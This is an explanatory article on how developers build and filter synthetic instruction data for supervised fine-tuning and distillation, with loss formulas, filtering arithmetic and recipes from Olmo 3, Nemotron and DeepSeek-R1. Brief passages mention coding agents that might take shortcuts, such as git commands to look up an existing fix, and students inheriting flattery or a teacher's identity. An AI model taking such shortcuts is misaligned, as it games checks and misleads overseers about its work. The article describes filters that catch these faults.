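# Synthetic instruction data filtered by humans or models: quality, bias and inherited behaviour

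## What is synthetic instruction data, and why is it used?

Synthetic instruction data consists of prompts paired with answers that a language model wrote. Developers use it to train another language model to behave as an assistant. The prompts may be factual questions or requests for code or writing. Developers usually generate more answers than they need and keep those that pass review by a person, another model or an automatic check. Synthetic data has mostly replaced the hand-written answers that companies used to train the first assistants, in large part because it is cheaper.

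### From base model to assistant

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To generate text, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers create a base model through pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of general text.

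A base model continues documents rather than answering requests. Given the line "How do I descale a kettle?", it may well continue with more household questions, because web pages often list questions together. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) called the pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

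Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) closes much of the gap. A developer collects prompts, attaches to each the text that a good assistant would produce, and trains the base model further on the pairs. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes the method as providing examples of correct responses to guide the model's behaviour. The usual word for the text a model writes in answer to a prompt is a completion. A single record in a filtered dataset might look like this invented one:

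| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge than on the counter? |
| Completion | Great question! Cold makes the starch in bread return to its crystalline form more quickly, so the crumb hardens sooner. To keep bread for longer, freeze it. |
| Score | 6 out of 7 |

The score comes from a judge, a human or model that rates completions or chooses between them. Suppose the developer keeps every record that scores 6 or more, and this one passes. Ordinary SFT then trains on only the prompt and the completion and does not use the score. Both the phrase "Great question!" and the explanation of starch go into the training set.

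### What the training step rewards

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the completion. Let $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $y_t$ after the prompt and all the earlier tokens of the completion. SFT adjusts $\theta$ to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

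*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training that follows pretraining, gives the loss for imitating another model's completions as the summed negative log-probability of the completion's tokens. Developers normally mask the prompt, leaving its tokens out of the sum, so that the model practises answering requests but not writing them.

For example, if the model gives the four tokens of a completion probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.22, 2.30 and 0.11, which add up to a loss of about 3.32. The third token, the least likely, accounts for more than two thirds of the loss, and training pushes hardest on it. The loss is calculated the same way whether that token carries the key fact of the completion or only a turn of phrase that the writer happens to favour.

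Filtering does not change this. If record $i$ has score $s_i$ and the developer's threshold is $\tau$, the loss over the whole dataset becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau] \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

where the bracketed indicator equals 1 if the record passes and 0 if it fails. The judge's opinion enters once, as a yes or no on the whole completion. Every token of an approved completion then counts in full, including the ones that the judge never considered or would have preferred to cut.

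With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss reproduces the distribution of approved completions, including habits that the filter left alone or made more common. Suppose 30% of the source model's completions end with an offer of further help. If the judge's approval doesn't depend on this offer, about 30% of the approved completions will have one, and the newly trained model will tend towards the same rate. If the judge mildly favours such offers, approving 60% of completions with one and 40% of those without, their share among approved completions rises to 39%.

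Ouyang and colleagues found that a model's skill at predicting the exact tokens of someone else's completion was a rather poor proxy for the quality people saw in the model's own completions. They trained their SFT models for 16 passes over the data. The loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after the first pass, the standard sign that a model has begun to memorise, but further passes kept raising people's ratings of the models' completions.

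### From human writers to human judges

The same paper introduced InstructGPT, the family of OpenAI models that set the pattern for later assistants. OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations of good completions. The prompts came partly from the contractors and partly from customers trying earlier versions of the models. The resulting SFT set had about 13,000 training prompts, which is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. OpenAI used it to fine-tune its base model, GPT-3.

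Contractors then turned from writing to judging. For a further set of 33,000 prompts they ranked between four and nine model-written completions each. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. Such pairs, with one completion marked as better than the other, are preference data. OpenAI used them to train a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and a completion and returns a single number $r_\theta(x, y)$. For a pair with preferred completion $y_w$ and rejected completion $y_l$, the loss is

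$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two completions with equal rewards have an even chance of being the preferred one, and a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance. The reward model thus works as an automatic stand-in for the contractors, with their inconsistencies built in: the contractors agreed with one another in only about 73% of comparisons.

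In the last stage, OpenAI trained the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes completions and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. Contractors preferred completions from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The earlier stages contributed to this result too, since SFT on demonstrations alone already beat GPT-3 with a carefully built prompt. Reinforcement learning then added a further clear gain.

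OpenAI also used its contractors' scores in a simpler method, which it called FeedME. The contractors rated completions for overall quality on a scale from 1 to 7, and OpenAI added those with the top score to the SFT data alongside the human demonstrations. According to OpenAI's description, relayed in a comment on the LessWrong post *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, the company trained text-davinci-002 this way and used reinforcement learning only for its successor, text-davinci-003. The post's author had earlier blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback for the strikingly uniform completions of text-davinci-002, and had to withdraw that explanation because the model had only gone through SFT on approved text.

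FeedME already had the main parts of a modern filtered dataset, since a model wrote the responses and humans judged them. Developers later used models for much of the judging too. Where a task has a checkable result, they can use a verifier, which tests correctness automatically, for example by comparing the model's answer to a sum with the known answer or by running a unit test (a short program that runs a piece of code and checks its output).

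### Teachers and students

The model that generates the data can differ from the one being trained. Developers now commonly collect completions from a stronger model, the teacher, and train an often smaller model, the student, to imitate them. This is called distillation, and it has two forms.

In the first, the student sees only text that the teacher has written, and the loss is the SFT loss above. The second uses the teacher's probabilities. At each position the student tries to match the probability that the teacher gives to every token $v$ in the vocabulary, not only to the one that the teacher happened to pick:

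$$-\sum_{t} \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{teacher}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training on the teacher's probabilities conveys much more information per token than training on its text. If the teacher assigned 45% to "rapidly" and 55% to "quickly", the text would show only whichever word was chosen. The method requires access to those probabilities and, in its basic form, a vocabulary shared by teacher and student. A developer who queries another company's model over the internet usually gets text and little more, so most distillation between companies uses text.

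Both forms can run offline, on completions that the teacher generated beforehand. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the completions and the teacher only scores their tokens. The scores then correct mistakes the student actually makes, and the developer has no teacher-generated completions to filter.

Lambert attributes the shift towards model-written data to better models. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, only people could write completions good enough to train on. Once models could write at that level, their text was cheaper and faster to revise, since a developer who wants a different style can regenerate a dataset without briefing new contractors. However, OpenAI's guide still describes SFT as often using human-written completions as the ground truth.

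The price difference is clearest for judging. Lambert puts a single preference judgement at between $1 and more than $10 from a human and under a cent from a model, so a human judgement costs at least a hundred times as much. At those prices, one judgement for each of the 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's preference set would cost from $33,000 to over $330,000 with human judges, and less than $330 with a model. These figures don't include the work of checking whether the model judges well. Written completions cost more than judgements from either source, because a contractor needs longer to compose a careful completion than to compare two, and a model has to generate more tokens. The price gap for completions is probably also wide, though a long completion from an expensive teacher model would narrow it.

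### How far the practice has spread

In November 2026 Reuters reported on more than 300 documents it had gathered from China, including research papers, patents, job advertisements, company filings and official policy papers. The investigation, carried in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, traced how distillation from American models moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Chinese companies have written software to collect completions automatically, and specialist workers prepare them for training.

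The projects Reuters described show that such datasets can be small and selective. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 completions from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a version of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba's researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese, and had refined and scored the completions before training smaller Qwen models on them. By February 2026 the imitated skills went beyond question answering to planning. A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, and used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

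A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because it saves computing power. An American model uses computing power to answer a hard question once, and a Chinese team can then reuse the answer in training as often as it likes. According to NDTV, distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller system, but it cannot reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for advanced computing power.

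Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that the practice is common, but not how much worse the student models would be without it. In July 2026, China's commerce ministry accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

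Distillation is not in itself illegal, but some companies restrict it in their terms. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' completions to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricts the training of competing systems without its permission. These terms do not prevent a company from distilling its own models, and Lambert describes AI laboratories routinely doing so with internal teacher models.

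A filtered dataset's usefulness depends on its quality, its variety and the traits a student inherits from it. Developers need to know whether training only on approved completions improves the student, and whether the judge approves what users would value. A filter that keeps selecting the same kind of completion may leave the student with fewer ways of answering. The student may also inherit the teacher's traits, meaning measurable tendencies such as flattery, refusal or a favourite word. It may pick these up from completions that passed every check. It may even pick them up from text whose content is unrelated to the trait, which researchers call subliminal learning.

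## How is a filtered dataset made?

To make a filtered dataset, a developer gathers prompts, has a teacher write completions, removes duplicates and test questions, rejects the completions that fail a check, and mixes the rest into a training set. Large projects follow these steps separately for maths, code, conversation and other tasks, often with a different teacher and filter for each.

### Gathering prompts

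Writing instruction data by hand is slow because it takes imagination to invent new tasks and expertise to solve them. *Self-Instruct* (2022) proposed giving both jobs to a base model. The method starts with 175 human-written instructions. The model reads some of them as examples and writes new instructions, each with a completion and, where the task needs one, an input such as the topic of an essay. The developer discards poor and repetitive instructions, adds the rest to the pool and repeats the process, then trains the model on the result. According to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), Stanford University's 2023 assistant Alpaca combined this way of writing prompts with completions from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The method in that paper adds a step to widen the range of subjects. The model first lists topics, then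 writes instructions for each topic left after duplicates are removed.

Evol-Instruct, introduced in 2023 with the assistant WizardLM, makes existing prompts harder. A model rewrites each prompt by adding a constraint or requiring more steps of reasoning, or it writes a new prompt of the same kind. "List three ways to save water at home" might become "List three ways to save water in a rented flat, without tools and for under £20". *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent use of the technique, in which teacher models add constraints to simple instructions to turn them into difficult composite ones. The developers then filter the results with rules and a model that scores quality.

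Another way to get varied prompts is to include a persona, a short description of an imaginary person, in the request for each one. A maths problem for a beekeeper will probably differ from one for a bus driver. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used personas for 223,123 records that teach a model to follow precise instructions. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the training data for every stage.

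Magpie, a method from 2024, needs no starting prompts. Developers train assistants on conversations in which special markers show where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. If a developer gives such a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model writes a prompt, because the most likely continuation is something a user would ask. The developer then submits that prompt and collects the completion. For this to work, the developer must control the exact text that enters the model, which many commercial services don't allow.

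Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, started instead with human-written web documents and had a model write the instruction that each document would answer. The same model then picked the best pairs for training a stronger model, and the researchers ran the process twice. The completions are still human text, so a student model cannot learn a teacher's phrasing from them, but the teacher's choices still affect which documents the student is trained on.

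Prompts can also come from real users. WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, supplied 302,406 of the prompts for one Olmo 3 dataset. Such logs show what people ask for, but also contain a lot that a text-only assistant can't use. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic and removed some or all of the requests for images and repeated greetings. They found that the trained model behaved better in their informal tests.

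### Writing the completions

A teacher model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so developers use rejection sampling, in which they draw several completions to a prompt and train only on those that pass a filter. For some coding prompts, the Olmo 3 team drew up to 16 completions per prompt from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba.

Developers can also steer the teacher with instructions that the student won't see. For safety data, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report from the chip company NVIDIA, first assigns each prompt to one of several response modes. The teacher then reasons about the safety guidelines and writes a completion that follows them while mentioning them as little as possible.

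Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, goes further and has the model correct its own work. A model already trained to be helpful answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful. The developer then asks it to criticise its completion against one principle, picked at random from a written list called the constitution, and to rewrite the completion. This repeats several times, often with a different principle each time. The developer then fine-tunes a base model on the original prompts paired with the revised completions, along with ordinary helpful ones. These pairs leave out the principles and criticisms, so the fine-tuned model learns to give the revised kind of answer straight away. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of completions to produce preference data for reinforcement learning.

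Rejection sampling can only select from what the teacher model writes, so a developer who draws 16 samples and finds them all bad has nothing to keep. Revising a sample can produce text that the model would almost never write on its first attempt.

Synthetic conversations with several turns need user messages as well as assistant completions. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the report on the largest model in NVIDIA's series, describes using the same model to write both. The simulated user follows hand-written strategies, such as asking for clarification or challenging an assumption. NVIDIA deliberately left some mediocre completions in the earlier turns but trained the student only on the final completion, so that it would learn to recover from poor earlier answers without learning to produce them.

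### Removing duplicates and test questions

The SFT loss is a sum over records, so a record that appears ten times counts ten times. Removing duplicates prevents accidental repetition from determining how much each record counts, though developers also repeat material on purpose when they want to train a student model more heavily on it.

Test questions are a more serious problem. If a student has trained on the questions in a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, a high score may only reflect memory. Developers look for leaks by comparing n-grams, runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), a study of models that work through a computer's command line, removes any prompt that shares even one 14-gram with the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. The Olmo 3 team removed a record if it contained at least half of a test question's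 8-grams (ten of the 20 in a 27-token question). The team had to make exceptions for stock phrases and strings of single-character maths symbols, which match by chance. Neither rule reliably catches paraphrases.

While preparing data for an earlier stage of Olmo 3's training, Ettinger and colleagues found complete benchmark test or validation sets in widely used public datasets. They removed over 60,000 examples that matched one reading-comprehension benchmark, DROP. The leaks did not always inflate scores. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had leaked completely, but the model did better on it after the team removed the leaked copies, possibly because their format differed from the test's.

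### Deciding what to keep

Filtering by rules takes the least labour and compute. The Olmo 3 team removed completions with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning, excessive repetition, too many Chinese characters or signs of Chinese political values. It also removed completions that mentioned other AI developers, since a student model trained on them may give its teacher's name as its own.

Rules can also check how a model reached its result. In software tasks, the completion is often a long record of an agent reading files, editing code and running commands. NVIDIA's filter for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* requires each record to end with a valid submission. It also checks for agents that keep undoing their own edits, spend most of their turns reading without changing anything, leave debugging lines in the final code or never run the tests. The filter excludes certain commands in the version-control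 program git, some of which could presumably let an agent look up an existing fix. An agent with any of these faults may still solve the task, so testing only the final code would miss them.

Verifiers test the result. For Olmo 3's Python problems, GPT-4.1 wrote test cases and the team kept only the solutions that passed. For prompts with explicit constraints, such as a word limit, a small program checked each constraint. NVIDIA's pipeline for GPU code compiles each candidate, compares its numerical output with the expected result and measures its speed, then keeps the fastest of the correct ones. A verifier catches only the errors its tests cover, and a correct result can come from a bad method. *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (2025) keeps only search records that end in the right answer, then has a second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for shortcuts in the search or the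 reasoning.

Most conversational responses can't be checked against a right answer, so developers use models to judge them. For its chat data, NVIDIA generated several responses to each prompt with GLM-5, an open Chinese model, and used a reward model to choose the best. Other models judge responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. NVIDIA used this method to check its science data for correct format and sound reasoning.

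*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a filter with an exact threshold, though it was used on pretraining data, not SFT data. NVIDIA used Google's Gemma 4 to translate English documents into twelve Indian languages and then to score each translation against its source from 0 to 100. NVIDIA kept translations that scored at least 75. Gemma 4 rewrote the rest using the errors it had found, and NVIDIA kept the rewrites that passed a second check. The report warns that a model may favour its own translations when it judges them, which is one of several known biases in model judges.

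In these recipes, people mostly write the criteria and look at samples. For instance, NVIDIA used an automatic system to translate its safety data into six languages and back into English, then dropped examples whose similarity to the original fell below 0.8. This removed 10–15% of the examples in each language. People then read some of the highest- and lowest-scoring translations to check that the filter was catching real failures.

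### Mixing the parts

The developer still has to decide how much of each kind of data to use. Ettinger and colleagues tested this by adding as many as 100,000 examples from one other source at a time to a base set of 100,000 reasoning examples. Adding the persona-based instructions raised the score on IFEval, a test of following explicit constraints, from 35.7 to 70.4, but lowered the score on the coding test HumanEval from 35.4 to 25.0. Nearly every source helped on something, so the team kept at least part of each one.

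The final training run made two passes over the data. The team repeated it with several learning rates, which set the size of each parameter update, and made the final SFT model by taking a weighted average of the parameters from two of these runs.

### Olmo 3's Dolci data

The Olmo 3 team called its post-training datasets Dolci and made two for SFT. One trains Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and the other trains Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Grouping the published counts by kind of task gives the following totals, with the Think column showing the version for the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model:

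| Kind of task | Think | Instruct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conversation and precise instructions | 448,769 | 446,371 |
| Maths and science | 956,835 | 373,762 |
| Code | 669,354 | 328,614 |
| Safety | 89,642 | 110,295 |
| Multilingual | 98,597 | 99,987 |
| Logic puzzles and checkable reasoning | 0 | 470,454 |
| Tool use | 0 | 227,579 |
| Other | 5,271 | 95,050 |
| Total | 2,268,468 | 2,152,112 |

The Think dataset contains far fewer distinct problems than records. Its largest part has 752,997 records from OpenThoughts3, an earlier public dataset that repeats each maths problem 16 times with different completions, so this part covers only about 47,000 distinct problems. QwQ-32B wrote these completions and those for the new Python problems and the precise instructions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered the chat and safety prompts.

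Before training the larger, 32-billion-parameter model, the team ran a second filter that removed completions in which the model claimed to be something other than Olmo, along with irrelevant prompts. This cut the Think dataset by 14,552 records, or 0.6%. The first filter had evidently missed some of these, although it already checked for mentions of other developers.

For the Instruct dataset, the team stripped the reasoning from records that had it and replaced old completions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. Most of the tool-use records, about 200,000, are simulations in which OpenAI models wrote the user's request, the assistant's actions and the tool's replies. About 29,000 show a model using real tools. The simulated records cover 42,600 functions, compared with 11 in the real ones, but the real ones more often involve several steps for one request.

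### Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek-R1

NVIDIA's 2026 recipe is larger and draws on more teachers. These are some of its parts:

| Kind of task | Teacher | Records |
|---|---|---:|
| Maths without tools | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 1.9 million |
| Maths with tools | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.8 million |
| Competitive programming | GPT-OSS-120B | 3.5 million |
| Chip design | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B | 1.2 million |
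| Command-line tasks | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 370,000 |
| GPU code | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B | 100,000 |
| Web research | GPT-OSS-120B | 21,700 |

Together these come to nearly 9 million records. About four-fifths are maths and competitive programming tasks, whose results a program can often check. The teachers are all open models. GPT-OSS-120B is from OpenAI and the others are from DeepSeek, so NVIDIA, an American company, is training partly on text from Chinese models. The web research records come from a public set of 97,000. NVIDIA removed more than three-quarters of that set because the records lacked clear permission for commercial use.

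The first of two SFT stages used 204,800 sequences of up to 294,912 tokens each, or at most about 60 billion tokens in total. Each sequence contained many conversations.

DeepSeek made a smaller dataset for DeepSeek-R1, mostly from the model's own completions. It began with R1-Zero, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning without SFT, which reasoned well but wrote text that was hard to read and sometimes switched languages midway. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the data for the first round of SFT included R1-Zero completions that human annotators corrected after filtering. DeepSeek then trained the model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Lambert explains that near the end of this training, DeepSeek used rejection sampling on the model to build the main SFT dataset.

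*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this step produced about 600,000 reasoning records. About 200,000 more cover writing, factual questions and translation, and some of these were reused from the SFT data of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The report notes that most records contain a single exchange, which may limit the model in longer conversations.

Developers also reuse finished datasets. NVIDIA took its maths data from *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). That project had reused 822,000 tool-use conversations from an earlier Nemotron model, with completions by three Qwen models and GPT-OSS-120B. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which tests a new model design, trains on Olmo 3's Instruct SFT data unchanged. *Motif 3* (2026) draws most of its SFT data from selected Nemotron datasets. Models can therefore pick up a popular teacher's habits even if their developers never ran that teacher.

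### How many mistakes get through

The accuracy of a filtered dataset depends on the teacher as well as the judge. Suppose 30% of a teacher's completions are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 completions, it accepts 27 correct ones and 14 wrong ones. Filtering raises the share of correct completions from 30% to 66%, but the other 34% of the training set is still wrong.

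Drawing more samples improves coverage, which is the chance that at least one sample is correct. If samples are independent and each has a 30% chance of being correct, the coverage of eight samples is $1 - 0.7^8$, or 94%. Drawing more samples doesn't improve the accuracy of a dataset that keeps everything the judge accepts, and the chance that at least one of the eight is both wrong and accepted is 70%.

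The same judge gives much worse results on hard prompts. If only 5% of completions are correct, it accepts 4.5 correct and 19 wrong ones out of every 100, so only 19% of the accepted completions are correct. Easy prompts also yield more data. If 80% of completions are correct, the judge accepts 76 out of every 100, compared with 23.5 for the hard prompt. Unless the developer sets a quota for each prompt, the filter shifts the dataset towards problems the teacher can already solve.

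Better verifiers help mainly by accepting fewer wrong completions. If the judge in the first example accepted 2% of the wrong completions instead of 20%, about 95% of all the completions it accepted would be correct.

### What a filter does to a trait

The same arithmetic applies to any feature of a completion. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the teacher writes completion $y$ to prompt $x$, and $a(x,y)$ the probability that the judge accepts it. The probability of $y$ among the accepted completions is

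$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,a(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\,a(x,y')}$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now divide the completions into those with some trait, such as a flattering opening, and those without it. Write $p$ for the share with the trait before filtering and $q$ for the share afterwards. If the judge accepts a fraction $A_1$ of the completions with the trait and $A_0$ of those without, adding up the formula over each group and dividing one total by the other gives

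$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{A_1}{A_0}$$

Filtering multiplies the odds of a trait by the ratio of the two acceptance rates. Correctness is one such trait. In the example above, its odds start at 3 to 7, and filtering multiplies them by 4.5 (90% divided by 20%), which again makes the filtered data 66% correct.

A ratio of 1 leaves the trait's rate unchanged. A judge that ignores the trait can still produce a different ratio, because the trait may correlate with something the judge does check. For example, comments don't affect whether a program passes a unit test, but if 60% of a teacher's commented programs pass and 40% of its uncommented ones do, filtering will raise the share of commented programs.

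Keeping only the best of several completions can favour high scorers much more strongly than a score threshold does. Suppose a reward model scores a completion above 90% of the teacher's possible responses to the same prompt. The chance that it beats seven other samples is $0.9^7$, or 48%. For a completion with a median score, the chance is $0.5^7$, under 1%. Traits common among the top scorers therefore become more common in the dataset, and this effect grows with the number of samples.

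Small preferences also build up if developers repeat the process, training each student on filtered text and then using it as the next teacher. After $n$ rounds with the same acceptance ratio $r$, a trait's starting odds are multiplied by $r^n$. A trait that appears in 2% of completions and that the judge favours by 1.5 to 1 would reach about 3% after one round, 13% after five and 54% after ten. This assumes that every student copies its data exactly and that the judge's preference never changes. If a developer added fresh human text or replaced the judge between rounds, the growth would no longer follow this formula.

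## Does filtering make the trained model better?

Filtering often improves the trained model, though by less than the headline comparisons suggest. A fair test would compare the filtered data with a random sample of the same size, from the same pool, that covers as many topics. Few experiments do all of this. In one that comes close, a varied random sample closed more than half of the gap with the filtered data on one benchmark, but much less of it on another.

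### How faulty is unfiltered data?

For *Self-Instruct*, GPT-3 wrote 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples of them. One of the researchers checked 200 examples, each from a different instruction. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, and the input suited the instruction in 79%. Only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable, and 54% of the examples passed all three checks. With a sample this small, the 58% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Simple rules had already removed malformed and repetitive records, so GPT-3's raw text was presumably worse.

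Training on this data nevertheless raised GPT-3's score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. An early InstructGPT model scored 40.8. Before this training, GPT-3 usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop. A wrong completion in the right format could still teach it to attempt the task and then stop.

The completions in Alpaca's dataset came from a stronger teacher, text-davinci-003, but they had plenty of faults too. One record gives the median of 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9 as 5, when it is 4.5. For *CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023), 17 language experts reviewed about 6,000 of the 52,000 records and found 46.8% of those they reviewed deficient. The faults included instructions that no text model could carry out and completions that were incomplete or irrelevant. This figure isn't comparable with the one from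 the *Self-Instruct* audit, because the experts also marked completions down for lacking detail or warmth, so some of the deficient ones may have been correct.

The review took 129 person-days. At the same pace, checking all of Alpaca would take about 1,100, which explains the interest in automatic judges.

### The case for small, clean datasets

In 2023, *LIMA* showed that 1,000 good, hand-picked examples could be enough to train a capable assistant. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to get a similar benefit without the manual work. They asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of all 52,002 Alpaca completions from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 (18%) that scored at least 4.5. They then trained LLaMA, Meta's base model, separately on the filtered set, the full set and a random sample the same size as the filtered set.

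GPT-4 compared the resulting models' completions on four sets of test prompts and preferred the model trained on filtered data to the other two. Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter versions of the models trained on the filtered and full datasets, using 160 prompts. By majority vote, the model trained on filtered data won 63, tied 64 and lost 33.

Standard benchmarks gave a less flattering picture. These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter models:

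| Benchmark | Random 9,229 | Filtered 9,229 | All 52,002 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 31.89 | 33.76 | 33.01 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 25.88 | 26.03 | 25.87 |
| HumanEval (code) | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 |

The filtered set beat the random one in every row, but some margins were tiny. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the difference was one problem. The full dataset did best on MMLU, including with the larger student, where it scored 47.89 against 46.12 for the filtered set. Filtering therefore led to completions that judges preferred, but the models missed some knowledge of exam subjects that they would have gained from the discarded records.

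Chen and colleagues also varied the amount of data. With a threshold of 4.0, which kept 39,000 records, the student beat the full-data model on two of the four prompt sets and showed no advantage on the others. Training on random subsets of the 9,229 good records gave worse results than training on all 9,229, and about 6,000 were needed to match the full dataset. More good data therefore still helped, although the experiment is now used to argue for training on less.

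The method also worked on text written by people. Dolly is a collection of 15,000 prompts and completions by contributors at the software company Databricks. Students trained on 2,996 examples selected using ChatGPT's scores beat students trained on the whole set. The benefit was smaller when GPT-4 had written the completions to Alpaca's prompts, presumably because a better teacher leaves fewer errors for a filter to remove. Training on about a quarter of that data gave better results than training on the full set on two prompt sets, and comparable results overall.

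### Quality or variety?

Filtering by ChatGPT's scores removed a disproportionate share of programming records. Alpaca contained 718 records that mentioned one of four programming languages, and only 85 passed. At the average acceptance rate, about 127 would have passed. When Chen and colleagues compared the models skill by skill, the one trained on filtered data matched or beat the one trained on the full set on 22 of 29 skills. It showed no advantage on the other seven, which included coding.

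A selection method can prevent this by choosing from every subject separately, but then it becomes harder to tell whether a gain comes from the scores or from the spread of subjects. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CROWDSELECT*, provide enough detail to separate the two. They started from 100,000 prompts that 19 models had answered and that three reward models had scored. For each prompt they calculated three quantities:

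- difficulty, the average reward with its sign reversed, so that prompts most models answer badly score highest
- separability, the variance of the rewards across models
- stability, the degree to which larger models in a family earn higher rewards than smaller ones

Their full method puts these on a common scale and adds them, counting stability twice. It groups prompts of similar meaning into ten clusters and takes an equal number of top-scoring prompts from each. The student then trains on 1,000 prompts, each with its highest-rated completion.

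The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained as an assistant. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the completions in both benchmarks. Arena-Hard compares them with those of a fixed baseline model, and MT-Bench scores them out of 10.

| Training data | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|
| No further training | 74.4 | 6.20 |
| Random 1,000 | 74.8 | 6.36 |
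| Random, spread over 10 clusters | 80.9 | 6.44 |
| Random, spread over 30 clusters | 83.2 | 6.72 |
| Full method | 85.5 | 7.10 |

The full method scores 10.7 points higher on Arena-Hard than the plain random sample. Random picks spread over the same ten clusters gain 6.1 of those points without using the three quantities. On MT-Bench, the clusters account for only about an eighth of the improvement, so the three quantities do seem to contribute something, but the plain random sample is too weak a baseline to show how much.

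Training on poorly selected data can also make a model worse. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, another student that was already an assistant, scored 81.6 on Arena-Hard before any of this training. Training on 1,000 random records lowered its score to 78.2, while the full method raised it to 85.2. The full method barely changed its MT-Bench score. For a student like this, a filter may help partly by removing data worse than the completions the student already writes.

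### Why can a method win on a small pool and lose on a large one?

A judge's score mixes real quality with error, and picking the highest scores selects for both. Suppose that quality $q$ and error $e$ are independent and normally distributed with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, and that the score is $s = q + e$, with everything measured from its average. The expected quality of a completion with score $s$ is

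$$E[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s$$

If quality and error have equal variance, then on average half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean comes from quality and half from error. The top 1,000 of 5,000 completions average about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean in both quality and error. For the top 1,000 of a million, both figures rise to about 2.4.

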